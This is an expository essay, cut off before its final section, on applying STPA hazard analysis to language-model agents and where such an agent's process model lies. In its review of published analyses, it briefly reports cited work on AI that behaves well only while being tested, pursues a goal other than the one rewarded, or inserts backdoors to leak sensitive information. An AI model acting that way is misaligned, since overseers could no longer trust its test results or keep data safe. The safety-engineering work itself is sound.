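# Process models and flawed beliefs when a language model is the controller

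## What is a process model, and how does hazard analysis use it?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause harm, preferably before it is built. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from systems theory, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, cars, satellites, nuclear plants and software. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, whereas older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that break. In STPA, a controller sends commands to a process and receives information about it, and accidents follow when the commands do not suit the process's actual state.

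A controller is whatever sends the commands, such as a thermostat or a pilot. It has no direct access to the facts, so it relies on a process model, which is its internal picture of the process, its surroundings and any other controllers involved. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the room temperature, while a pilot's covers the aircraft, the weather, the autopilot and the intentions of air traffic control. People who use STPA call the contents of a process model beliefs, whether the controller is a pilot or a brake computer. In this sense, a belief is anything the controller acts on as true, and the term doesn't imply that the controller is conscious.

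Developers now also use language models as controllers. The language model writes commands, and ordinary software carries them out. Such a controller has no separately designed process model, so it is not obvious what would count as a false belief or where an engineer should look for one.

### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the method in a handbook for practitioners, using an airliner's wheel brakes as the main example. The first step defines the purpose of the analysis. A loss is anything unacceptable to the system's stakeholders, such as a death, a damaged aircraft or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions, such as an aircraft being too close to other objects on the ground. Bad weather does not count as a hazard, because the designers cannot control it.

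In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of feedback loops that shows who controls what. In a diagram of aircraft braking, the flight crew is above the Brake System Control Unit, a computer that can brake automatically after landing, and the computer is above the brakes. Commands run down the diagram and information runs up. An arrow means only that a channel exists. The analyst does not assume that anyone obeys the commands or that the information is right.

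In the third step, the analyst checks each command for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a hazard under stated conditions. It can take four forms: the controller omits a command that the situation requires, gives one that it should not give, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The analyst records the action even if a backup would probably prevent harm, because STPA is a worst-case analysis.

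The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a good command might fail to reach the process or have no effect on it.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in comparisons with older techniques such as fault tree analysis, STPA found every causal scenario they found and many more, often ones involving software. Leveson and Thomas deliberately left references out of their handbook, so a reader cannot check the claim there.

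### Round the control loop

In an ordinary landing with automatic braking, the wheels touch the runway, and switches in the landing gear register the aircraft's weight. The switches send this feedback, or information about the process, to the brake computer, whose process model changes from "in flight" to "landed". The computer's control algorithm chooses actions based on its process model and inputs. If the crew has armed the system, the algorithm issues a braking command after touchdown. The hydraulics then press on the brakes, the wheels slow down, and sensors send the new wheel speed back to the computer.

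The process model therefore contains what the controller believes, and the control algorithm determines how the controller acts on those beliefs. Either can be at fault while the other is sound. "Brake after landing" is a sensible rule, but a computer that follows it will brake during takeoff if its process model is stuck on "landed". The handbook also gives an example of the reverse, in which a crew correctly learns from a warning that the brake computer has a fault, but leaves it on because the operating procedures don't include switching it off. Better sensors would not help here, because the crew already knows about the fault.

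A process model can contain much more than the present state of the process. Leveson and Thomas include beliefs about earlier states, predictions, the capabilities of equipment and the behaviour of other controllers. Many industrial controllers compute their output from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error changes, each multiplied by a constant that an engineer has tuned. Leveson and Thomas also treat those constants as beliefs about how the process responds. If the constants are wrong, the controller can become unstable. Even in conventional engineering, then, part of the process model may consist of numbers that shape the controller's behaviour but can't be read as a list of facts.

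The line between the control algorithm and the process model is also less firm than it looks in a diagram. In an appendix, Leveson and Thomas say that the automated control algorithm both chooses actions and keeps the process model up to date, and that it makes no difference if a designer separates these two jobs. This is probably true for a brake computer, since an engineer can read the code for both.

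### The actual condition comes first

The handbook's format for an unsafe control action lists the controller, the type of error, the command, the condition that makes the command unsafe, and the resulting hazard. In one of the braking examples, the automatic brake "provides Brake command during a normal takeoff". Leveson and Thomas call the condition, here the takeoff, the "context". "Unsafe condition" is a clearer term when discussing language models, because "context" could be confused with the context window, the text a model receives.

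The unsafe condition has to be the actual state. Leveson and Thomas give a wrong version of the same entry, in which the automatic brake provides the command "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". They object that this confuses the unsafe action with one of its causes.

The mistake matters because analysts turn each unsafe control action into a requirement by reversing it. The correct entry becomes a rule that the computer must not brake during a normal takeoff. The wrong entry would become a rule that the computer must not brake because of a false belief. A computer that had an accurate process model but braked during takeoff because of a programming error would not break that rule. The wrong entry would also give analysts little reason to look for other causes, because it already names one.

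A further reason is that a process-model flaw is a mismatch between what the controller believes and what is true, so an analyst needs to know both to identify it. The third step specifies the facts, here that the aircraft is taking off. In the fourth step, the analyst can then ask which beliefs would lead the controller to brake, and how it could have formed them while the aircraft was taking off.

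### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact from the surface. Its descent engines had to stop as soon as the legs touched the ground, so each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, tests showed that these sensors could give a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The software accepted the signal as a real landing if it lasted for two consecutive readings.

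Thomas Young, who led an independent assessment of the loss, put the unfolding of the legs at a height of about 4.8 kilometres and the engine shutdown at about 40 metres, Spaceflight Now reported. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, explained that the software only began to use the sensor data at 40 metres, where the engines would have stopped at once and the lander would have fallen, hitting the ground at 22 metres per second. The false signal had ended long before the lander reached 40 metres, but the software acted on a value stored several kilometres higher up.

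This is a reconstruction, because the lander sent back no measurements during its descent. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed the mission, and its Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives premature engine shutdown as the probable cause. The board could not exclude other causes but had little doubt about this one. It also found that before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing had satisfied them. The software turned out not to behave as its designers intended.

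Thomas (2024) analyzes the case using STPA in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*. The unsafe control action is that the computer commands the thrusters to be disabled when the spacecraft is in the air, which is its actual condition. The computer's belief that the spacecraft is on the ground appears only in the explanation of that action, where leg vibration produces a touchdown signal and the signal produces the belief.

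No part of the lander had to break for this to happen. The sensors reacted to movement in the legs, as expected, and the software followed its rule. Accounts of the mistake differ a little. According to Dr. Dobb's, the engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but the requirement did not describe them specifically, so the software designers failed to allow for them. According to Leveson and Thomas, the signals were missing from the software requirements altogether, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor.

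### Four ways to a false belief

Concluding that the lander's process model was wrong would be correct, but it would give an engineer nothing to build a safeguard against. Leveson and Thomas therefore warn, "Do not stop with 'flawed process model' in your causal analysis." The analyst has to find out why the process model could be wrong, and they give four general causes.

The controller may receive incorrect information. The lander is an example, on the usual reading, because its software received a touchdown signal in mid-air.

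The controller may also receive correct information and misinterpret or ignore it. When an aircraft's anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the aircraft is still moving fast. A brake computer that interprets this accurate reading to mean the aircraft has stopped will stop braking halfway down the runway.

Information may arrive late or never. On a wet runway, the wheels can skim over the water without spinning up, so the brake computer gets no sign of touchdown and continues to act as if the aircraft were in flight. Default values make this kind of error easy to overlook. The collision-avoidance system on airliners (TCAS) starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in the air, where those values may be wrong.

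Finally, the necessary information may not exist anywhere in the design. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots had no cue that they had stopped, and they pressed harder and longer than necessary. The best remedy was to add the missing movement to the simulation, since stronger pedals or more training would have treated only the symptom.

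Controllers often fill gaps in feedback with an assumption. A flight computer that orders the elevator, the control surface on the tail, to move by a certain angle may record that it has moved. If the actuator jams and no sensor reports the elevator's position, the process model is now wrong because the computer recorded its own command as carried out. Leveson and Thomas consider this a common flaw, and note that engineers can check an algorithm for it but that it is harder to prevent in people.

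Naming one of the four causes is not always specific enough to act on. In the wet-runway example, the handbook first gives a draft scenario that ends with "touchdown indication is not received" and marks it as unfinished. The finished version includes possible reasons. The wheels may hydroplane, filtering may delay the speed signal, a crosswind landing may produce conflicting indications, or a sensor or switch may fail. If the analysis covers security, another possible reason is that an attacker faked the signal. A redundant sensor would help if the first one broke, but not if the runway was wet, because both sensors would measure the same low wheel speed.

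### Correct input and inadequate input

John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, has also developed a stricter way to search for causes. He was already presenting it in 2016, before the handbook came out. He starts from the unsafe control action and first looks at what input the controller received. In Class 1 scenarios, the input correctly indicated the unsafe condition, but the controller still acted unsafely. In Class 2, the condition was real but the input did not adequately indicate it. In the other two classes, the controller does nothing wrong. The problem arises between the controller and the process in Class 3, and in the process itself in Class 4.

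Thomas applies the first two classes to the Mars Polar Lander. In the Class 2 scenario, which matches the probable history, the lander was in the air but the touchdown signal did not show this. Thomas then asks how this could happen if nothing failed. A sensor that has not failed gives the output its specification requires for its input, so if the output was "not in the air", the input must have been vibration above some threshold. The analyst therefore looks next at the legs. In the Class 1 scenario, the sensors correctly showed that the lander was in the air, and Thomas asks why the controller might have shut down the engines anyway. As far as anyone can tell, this is not what happened on Mars, but a designer would want to rule it out too.

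Thomas distinguishes Class 1 from Class 2 by whether the problem arises inside the controller or in the information it receives. False beliefs occur in both classes, because a controller can receive correct information and still misinterpret it, as the brake computer does when it misreads a momentary zero.

To help analysts with Class 1, Thomas provides a more detailed diagram of the controller. The controller first interprets its inputs and updates the process model. The control algorithm then uses the process model to choose an action. The diagram also shows the controller's responsibilities (the goals it has to meet) and its current state, such as a failure or a special operating mode. When an action is unsafe despite correct input, the analyst examines each of these parts in turn and also checks whether another input contradicted or overrode the correct one.

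Thomas's notable addition is to treat interpretation as a separate step between the information and the belief. The handbook lists misinterpretation among the causes of a flawed process model and elsewhere assigns updating to the control algorithm. Thomas bases his categories of interpretation error on the four forms of unsafe control action: a belief may never change from its initial value, it may change wrongly, it may change too early or too late, or the updating may stop too soon or go on too long.

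The lander shows why the separate step is useful, but also that it leaves room for judgement. Thomas treats the touchdown signal as inadequate feedback. One could also place the fault in interpretation, because the sensors correctly registered movement in the legs and the software's rule treated two consecutive readings as a landing. Which is right depends on whether the analyst takes the input to be a signal of touchdown or of leg movement. The first description suggests repairing the sensor, and the second suggests changing the rule.

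Thomas says that every trial over eight years, on projects from satellites to software at Google, found scenarios that earlier work had missed. He lists the projects but gives no counts, and he concedes that the stricter form takes longer to teach and learn.

### The parts of a language model agent

STPA already handles human controllers, for whom no executable model exists. A language model agent is another kind of controller, and its parts do not correspond neatly to Thomas's boxes.

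The language model at the centre is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the network computes the next set of probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. If the network gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). The software nearly always picks the highest-scoring token when *T* is low, and picks other tokens more often as *T* rises. The same text can therefore lead to different outputs on different runs.

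The context window is the text the model receives when it produces its next output, and its length is limited. In an agent, it usually contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of the work so far. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, assembles this text before each call to the model. When the record grows too long, the scaffold may cut or summarise it, and may store notes elsewhere and bring them back later.

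The model can open a file or send an email only by writing a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a program and the values to run it with. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the program, adds the result (the tool output) to the context window, and calls the model again.

Suppose a user asks such an agent to free up space on a server. The model writes a tool call that lists the largest folders, and the list comes back as text. One folder is named "backup_old", and the model writes a second tool call that deletes it. In STPA's terms, the list is feedback and the deletion is a control action. If the folder held the only copy of the company's records, the deletion is an unsafe control action, which the analysis would record as "the agent deletes the folder when no other copy of the records exists".

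The analyst next asks what the agent's process model contained about that folder. The lander's software stored a touchdown value that an engineer could locate, but the designers of the file-cleaning agent may not have written a variable for whether another copy exists.

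## What in a language model agent plays the part of the process model?

To find out what the file-cleaning agent believed about the folder, an analyst first has to decide which part of the agent to examine. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) faced a similar problem in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, their analysis of a proposed flight test in which a neural network steers one aircraft into formation with another. They suggest that a traditional controller's process model might be "some form of estimation" and a person's might be a mental model. Their network has no obvious counterpart to either, because it learns by trial and error to map observations directly to control actions.

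A language model agent maps text to actions in much the same way, but it also has a scaffold that stores information, so an analyst can look for the process model in several places.

### The agent as a loop

Let *c<sub>t</sub>* be the text in the context window at the *t*-th call to the model, *a<sub>t</sub>* what the model writes in reply, and *o<sub>t+1</sub>* the tool output that comes back. Two lines then describe the agent:

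*a<sub>t</sub>* ~ *p*(*a* | *c<sub>t</sub>*)

*c<sub>t+1</sub>* = *f*(*c<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t+1</sub>*)

In the first line, the reply is a random draw whose probabilities depend on the context window. In the second, *f* stands for the work of the scaffold.

In the simplest case, *f* only adds text to the end. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the entire history with every request, so the server does not have to store the conversation. When the history grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

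The actual state of the server that the agent is cleaning does not appear in the first line and can affect the agent only through the text. If two servers have produced the same text so far, but only one holds a second copy of the records, the agent is equally likely to delete the folder on either.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, use the same reasoning to prove that an agent limited to the visible conversation cannot reliably keep a secret. Suppose such an agent hosts a game of Hangman, and the conversation so far fits two different words. The player guesses a letter that occurs in only one of them. The agent's reply probabilities are the same whichever word is the secret, so it cannot guarantee a correct answer in both cases, even if it chooses its reply at random.

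Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models for a hidden choice of this kind. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs per number. If a model had settled on a number beforehand and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" would add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was close to zero. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.085, but its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. These models are now old, but a more capable one would still have only the text to work from, unless its scaffold stored the number.

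### Does the cache hold anything extra?

Besides text, the software that runs a language model stores a key-value cache. For each token, every layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses to draw information from that token when processing later ones. The software saves these lists because recomputing them for each new token would be slow. The cache could look like a hidden memory that holds the agent's picture of the situation.

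*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cache adds no information. The network computes the cache's contents, called keys and values, from the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads and updates. Before the first layer, that vector is the network's stored entry for the token, so the text and the weights (the numbers the network learned in training) determine everything that follows. Qasim and colleagues removed the cache and recomputed its contents in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. When the software always picked the most probable token, the models produced the same 30 tokens with and without the cache.

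The six models are small, but the argument depends on architecture, not size. A technical exception is layers that look back over only a sliding window of recent tokens, where rebuilding the keys also requires each token's position in that window.

The cache can't add information, but a reduced cache can lose some. Qasim and colleagues also tried five methods that save memory by discarding cache entries, and these reproduced only 5 to 28% of the original tokens. If an operator runs an agent with such a method, the log may contain a sentence that the network could no longer fully use.

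With an ordinary cache, the model's picture of the situation at each call is the same one it would compute from scratch from the context window. The brake computer's "landed" value, by contrast, stays in memory until something changes it.

### What an explicit estimate looks like

Some controllers store their uncertainty as a number. The standard method is the Bayes filter, which maintains a probability for each possible state of the process. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, sets out its two steps. The filter first predicts how the last action changed the state:

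*b̃<sub>t</sub>*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s* | *s′*, *a<sub>t−1</sub>*) *b<sub>t−1</sub>*(*s′*)

It then corrects the prediction using the new observation:

*b<sub>t</sub>*(*s*) = *G*(*o<sub>t</sub>* | *s*) *b̃<sub>t</sub>*(*s*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *G*(*o<sub>t</sub>* | *j*) *b̃<sub>t</sub>*(*j*)

Here *b<sub>t</sub>*(*s*) is the probability that the process is in state *s*, *P* describes how actions change the state, and *G* gives the probability of each observation in each state.

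Suppose an agent issues a command to create a folder, and such commands fail 5% of the time. After the prediction step, the probability that the folder is missing is 5%. The command returns no message in 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and this time it returns none. The probability of failure is now

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2%. The agent then lists the directory, and the folder isn't there. A listing without the folder has a probability of 99% after a failure and 1% after a success, perhaps because the agent sometimes lists the wrong directory. Listing a directory changes nothing in it, so the prediction step leaves the 1.2% alone, and the correction gives

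(0.0116 × 0.99) / (0.0116 × 0.99 + 0.9884 × 0.01) ≈ 0.54.

The folder is therefore only slightly more likely to be missing than present, even though the listing seems conclusive. Without the earlier silence, the same listing would have raised the probability of failure to about 84%. The filter can discard the silence after updating its probability, because the updated probability already includes the silence's effect.

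A language model agent in the same position has the command, the empty reply and the listing in its context window. It does not have to store 54% or any other estimate. The model might write that the command probably failed, and that sentence would become part of the text for the next call, but nothing in the loop requires the model to write this or to get the odds right.

The probabilities the model computes are for what it will write next. A 54% chance that it issues the command again is not an estimate of the probability that the folder is missing. Raising the temperature would change the chance of a repeat without any new evidence about the folder. Dixon's own design keeps the two kinds of probability separate by having a language model supply evidence to a Bayes filter outside it.

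### Five candidates

A process model is useful to an analyst if people can examine and correct it and if it affects what the agent does. The candidates differ on all three points.

| Candidate | Can an analyst inspect it? | Can a designer change it? | Does it determine the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the context window | Mostly, from logs | Yes, through the scaffold | With fixed weights and settings, it sets the probabilities |
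| Internal activations | Only with access to the network, and not as plain statements | Seldom in practice | Yes, but the text and weights determine them |
| Knowledge in the weights | Only indirectly, by testing | By further training, or by stating facts in the text | Partly, and most where the text is silent |
| Memory and state in the scaffold | Yes | Yes | Only if it enters the context window or the scaffold acts on it |
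| Beliefs attributed from behaviour | Only the behaviour is visible | Not directly | No, they are a description of it |

The text in the context window is a natural candidate for the process model when a language model is the controller. Two papers on the control theory of language models, *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) and *When control meets large language models* (2026), treat this growing sequence of tokens as the system's state. Both papers are about how a prompt steers a model, so in their terms the model is the process under control rather than the controller.

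Some of the text in an agent's context looks like a conventional process model. Codex, for example, starts a conversation by inserting the current working directory and the type of command shell. Leveson and Thomas describe something similar on the Space Shuttle, where flight data went straight into the process model shortly before launch.

The resemblance weakens when a fact changes. If the working directory changes during a conversation, Codex adds a new message and leaves the old one in place, because the server can reuse its stored computation only if the earlier text is unchanged. The context window then contains both directories, and the model has to treat the later one as current. A conventional process model would overwrite the old value.

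The output may also contradict a fact in the text. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. In one version, they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 trials. The rate for a current model may be much lower, but an analyst can't assume that the agent acts on a statement just because it is in the log.

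Not everyone can read the whole text. Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form, and its shortened histories also include an encrypted item. The person running Codex can store these items but can't read them.

**Internal activations** are the numbers that the network computes as it processes the text, including the residual stream. They affect the agent's action more directly than the text does. When Qasim and colleagues transferred residual vectors from a run on one task into a run on another, the output probabilities followed the transferred vectors exactly. If the agent has misread a sentence, the misreading must show up somewhere in these numbers. It is hard to find because no list specifies which numbers stand for "another copy exists", and experiments on reading facts from activations need access that companies rarely give to outsiders.

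The knowledge in a language model's weights stays the same from call to call and acts like a controller's default values at start-up. In the airliner collision-avoidance system (TCAS), such defaults can be wrong after a restart in the air. A language model effectively restarts at every call, so the knowledge in its weights fills any gap in the context window.

In the number game, for example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o agreed in about 60% of runs at the standard temperature that its number was 7, although the conversation contained no number. The file-cleaning agent may have filled in missing information in the same way. Its context window did not mention a second copy, but a folder named "backup_old" resembles many folders that people could safely delete.

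An engineer can look up the defaults in TCAS and decide whether they suit an aircraft in flight, but a language model's defaults can't be looked up. An analyst has to find them by leaving a fact out of the text and seeing what the model does. A new version of the model may have different defaults. Leveson and Thomas raise a comparable worry about aircraft software that a manufacturer updates over the internet without the pilot's involvement.

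**Memory and state in the scaffold** are the easiest candidate to inspect and change because they are ordinary files, databases and variables. They can also supply memory that the model lacks. Baldelli and colleagues gave agents a private memory that the model updates every turn and the scaffold puts back into the prompt. This restored consistency in Hangman and in a medical exercise where the agent plays a patient with a hidden illness.

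However, a stored fact, such as a note in a file that "backup_old" holds the only copy of the records, will not influence the model unless the scaffold loads it. Some scaffold state affects actions without passing through the model. For example, Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox that restricts which files and network connections a command can reach. It separately gives the model a message describing those restrictions, but the sandbox would still apply if the message were wrong.

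**Beliefs attributed from behaviour.** An observer who sees the deletion might conclude that the agent believed another copy existed. STPA analysts reason about people in a similar way, since they can't inspect a pilot's mental model directly. This approach works with any agent, even one whose text and activations are unavailable.

The weakness of inferring beliefs from behaviour is that a belief inferred from an action adds nothing to an explanation of that action. The agent may have deleted the folder without representing whether copies existed. Behaviour is more informative when an experimenter varies the questions over many runs, as Huang and colleagues did. A single "no" would have been compatible with almost anything, but their totals near zero are hard to reconcile with a model that had a fixed number in mind and answered honestly.

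Of the five, the context window is the best place to start. People can mostly read and change it, and every model output depends on it. But it is closer to the evidence for a belief than to the belief itself, because the network has to interpret it and the weights fill in whatever it omits. For each important fact, an analyst could therefore record what the context contains about it and what the model tends to assume when the context omits it. For the deleted folder, the first entry would be a name in a list with no mention of copies, and the second would be blank until someone ran the test.

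### Where does the controller end?

The choice among these candidates also depends on what counts as the controller. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and they advise including the parts that its designers have some control over. On that advice, a developer's analysis of an agent should cover both the model and the scaffold, but it could draw them as one controller or two.

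A narrow boundary encloses the model alone. It fits the first line of the loop, where the model receives a context window, writes a reply and retains nothing. It also separates a network that nobody can check line by line from ordinary code that engineers can check. Analysts can then see the scaffold's decisions, such as cutting a warning out of a long history, as possible unsafe control actions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes this approach in an STPA of software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. It treats the model, the layer that validates its output and the part that holds votes on results as separate controllers. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model and a report released with unresolved validation errors. An analyst could easily miss both if the whole tool were one box.

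The drawback is that the controller has hardly any beliefs of its own about the current situation. Everything specific to the task counts as outside input, including text the same model wrote a minute earlier, so nearly every false belief looks like bad input.

A wide boundary includes both the model and the scaffold in the controller. The controller then has a process model that lasts from one call to the next and changes as tool outputs arrive, as a process model in STPA should. Engineers likewise normally count a brake computer's memory as part of the controller. But with this boundary, "flawed process model" can mean a lost file, a poor summary or a misread sentence, and each needs a different repair.

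Suppose the file-cleaning agent starts copying the records to another server and immediately writes a note that they are safe there. The copying stops halfway. The next day, the scaffold puts the note into the context window, and the agent deletes the original folder.

With the wide boundary, the note is a belief, and it is false because the agent recorded that its command had been carried out, like the flight computer that assumes the elevator has moved. With the narrow boundary, the note is feedback, and the model may have made a reasonable decision based on a false report.

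The choice of boundary can also change how the accident is classified. Under the narrow boundary, it is one of Thomas's Class 2 scenarios, because the input on the second day did not show that the other copy was incomplete. Under the wide boundary, the class depends on what the copying tool reported on the first day. If the tool reported an error and the agent ignored it, the controller had correct input and the scenario belongs in Class 1. If the tool reported nothing, the scenario belongs in Class 2.

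The two drawings also suggest different safeguards. The wide one focuses on how the note was written, so a designer might require the agent to verify a copy before recording it. The narrow one focuses on how the note reached the model, so a designer might have the scaffold date the note and mark the claim as unverified. Either measure could have saved the records, and a careful designer would probably want both.

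An analyst can combine the drawings by following the handbook's brake example. Leveson and Thomas first show the Brake System Control Unit as a single controller and later divide it into an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller. The analyst can likewise start with the wide boundary, which is enough to establish that deleting the only copy is unsafe, and separate the model from the scaffold when looking for causes. The analyst should then specify which boundary each loss scenario uses. Otherwise the engineer checking the agent's beliefs and the engineer checking the feedback may each leave the false note to the other.

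## How have published hazard analyses represented what the model believes?

If an analyst lists what a controller's process model contains, colleagues can check each entry and ask how it might be false. Seven works published from 2023 to 2026 apply STPA, or ideas from it, to language models and similar AI systems, but none publishes such a list for the AI model itself. Some fill in the process model of the people who supervise the AI, and others treat the AI as a single block that can produce a wrong answer. An earlier analysis of a neural network that flies an aircraft relies on a separate safety check.

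### A safety filter around a neural network

In the formation flight that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the network's commands would first pass through a separate program called run-time assurance. If *u*<sub>des</sub> is the network's command and *x* is the state of the aircraft, this program sends

*u*<sub>act</sub>(*x*) = argmin<sub>*u*</sub> ‖*u*<sub>des</sub> − *u*‖², subject to *BC<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every *i*

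Each *BC<sub>i</sub>* is a safety condition, such as keeping clear of the lead aircraft. The program chooses, from the commands that meet every condition, the one closest to the network's command. The conditions have to account for future motion, because an aircraft at the minimum safe distance may already be closing too fast to avoid a collision.

With this design, the network's errors about the situation matter less. If the network gets the distance wrong and steers toward the lead aircraft, the filter can still correct the command, because it works independently of the network and uses an explicit state that engineers can inspect. But the filter needs an accurate *x*. A similar filter for the file-cleaning agent would need information on whether another copy of the records existed, which is what the agent lacked.

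### Beliefs about the model

*Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes a tool at The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit that advises on space programmes. Managers there write weekly reports about their customers. One language model picks out passages with a negative tone as possible risks, and a second compares these risks across customers. If two customers' risks are at least 65% similar, the tool passes them to a person as a possible problem for several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base.

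Crombie and Byrne found 13 control structures and showed two, both with people as controllers. In one, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report bad news, and its process model is how well the training works. In the other, a developer tunes the language model. The developer's control algorithm is the required rate of false alarms, and the process model is the rate achieved so far. If the language model's training results made it look more accurate than it was, the developer might stop tuning too early.

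Neither process model includes how the language model interprets a report. The language model's mistakes appear earlier in the analysis, in the list of hazards, which includes the system overlooking an important risk.

The slides give 69 loss scenarios tied to unsafe control actions, but the breakdown adds up to 83:

| Cause | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Inadequate control algorithm, unsafe input from another controller, or controller failure | 39 |
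| Process-model flaw | 19 |
| Inadequate feedback | 25 |
| Sum | 83 |
| Total stated | 69 |

Crombie and Byrne do not explain the difference of 14. They may have counted 14 scenarios under both process-model flaws and inadequate feedback, since poor feedback often causes a false belief, or they may have simply made a mistake. Double counting would leave 30 separate scenarios in those two groups, and adding the 39 gives 69. Their breakdown of a further 86 scenarios, in which the fault lies outside the controller, adds up.

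Readers therefore can't safely conclude that 19 of 69 scenarios, or 28%, came from false beliefs. The proportion also depends on the procedure, because the 39 come from applying the same three causes once to each of the 13 structures. The slides don't show how many of the 19 flawed process models, if any, belong to a language model.

The analysis produced more than 100 proposed safeguards. Those specific to AI include choosing suitable training data and monitoring the model's inputs. Crombie and Byrne had also begun to analyse a neural network that finds faint objects in infrared images. It processes each image independently, so it carries no beliefs from one to the next. Their early conclusion was that developers would need tools to analyse the statistics from the monitors on its input and output.

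*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as the AI's understanding, from its training, of how the controlled process works. This definition corresponds to knowledge in the weights, one of the five candidates. It leaves out the present state of the process, which training can't supply.

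Barrett and colleagues then turn to human controllers and place the AI inside the process they control. They list six ways in which these people's beliefs about the AI can be wrong:

- They think its developers rewarded the intended goal, but the reward was slightly different.
- They think it pursues the goal its developers rewarded, but it has learned another.
- They take good behaviour in tests as proof of alignment, but the AI was behaving well only because it was being tested.
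- They underestimate its capabilities.
- They overestimate its capabilities.
- They don't notice that conditions have moved away from those it was trained on.

Barrett and colleagues work through the example of an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag possible bomb plots. People check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. If the suspects start using a new code, the agent may miss a plot while its supervisors continue to trust it. Barrett and colleagues treat this as an outdated process model in the supervisors.

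A false belief in the agent could also explain the same event. If the agent is a controller and flagging is its control action, then failing to flag a real plot is an unsafe control action, explained partly by the agent's belief that the conversation is harmless. Barrett and colleagues do not pursue this explanation because they exclude automated AI controllers from their study. They recommend regular audits and a procedure for managing change, which should help supervisors keep their beliefs up to date. The agent would need other help to understand the new code, such as recent examples.

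In an earlier STPA, Simon Mylius examined how a coding agent could leak sensitive information by inserting backdoors. The analysis reportedly found causes that less structured methods might miss.

### Wrong documents and wrong answers

Many question-answering systems use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the language model's context window. In these systems, an analyst can at least separate the information the model received from how the model used it.

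*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) applies STPA to a proposed system that would answer questions about military planning orders, each more than 100 pages long. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information. Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions and assigns most of them to particular components. Three belong to the embedding model, which turns text into numbers for the search, four to the retrieval software and four to the language model.

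Two of the entries are that the retrieval software provides irrelevant records and that the language model provides a non-factual response. Schulker shows no process model connecting them. Suppose a planner asks how much fuel a unit has, and the system gives the figure from last month's order. If the search found only that order, the language model had inadequate input, so this is a Class 2 scenario in Thomas's scheme. If the search also found the current order and the model used the old one, it is Class 1. "Non-factual response" covers both, although better searching would help only in the first case. The safeguards Schulker proposes are careful data selection, automated testing and a set interval for retraining.

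*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) cites this work in a broader hazard model for retrieval systems. It combines the search and the language model in one block. A person enters a question, the block produces an answer, and the person acts on it. The paper identifies six critical scenarios. In its fictional business example, only a poor answer that nobody notices is rated high for both technical risk and impact. None of the six scenarios includes a belief held by the language model.

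Charnetzki and Pomales propose tests that are more detailed than their hazard model, but they report no test results. Context recall measures whether the search found the information needed, and faithfulness measures whether the answer agrees with the passages retrieved. Together, these measures could show whether the old fuel figure came from the search or from the language model.

### A coding agent as controller

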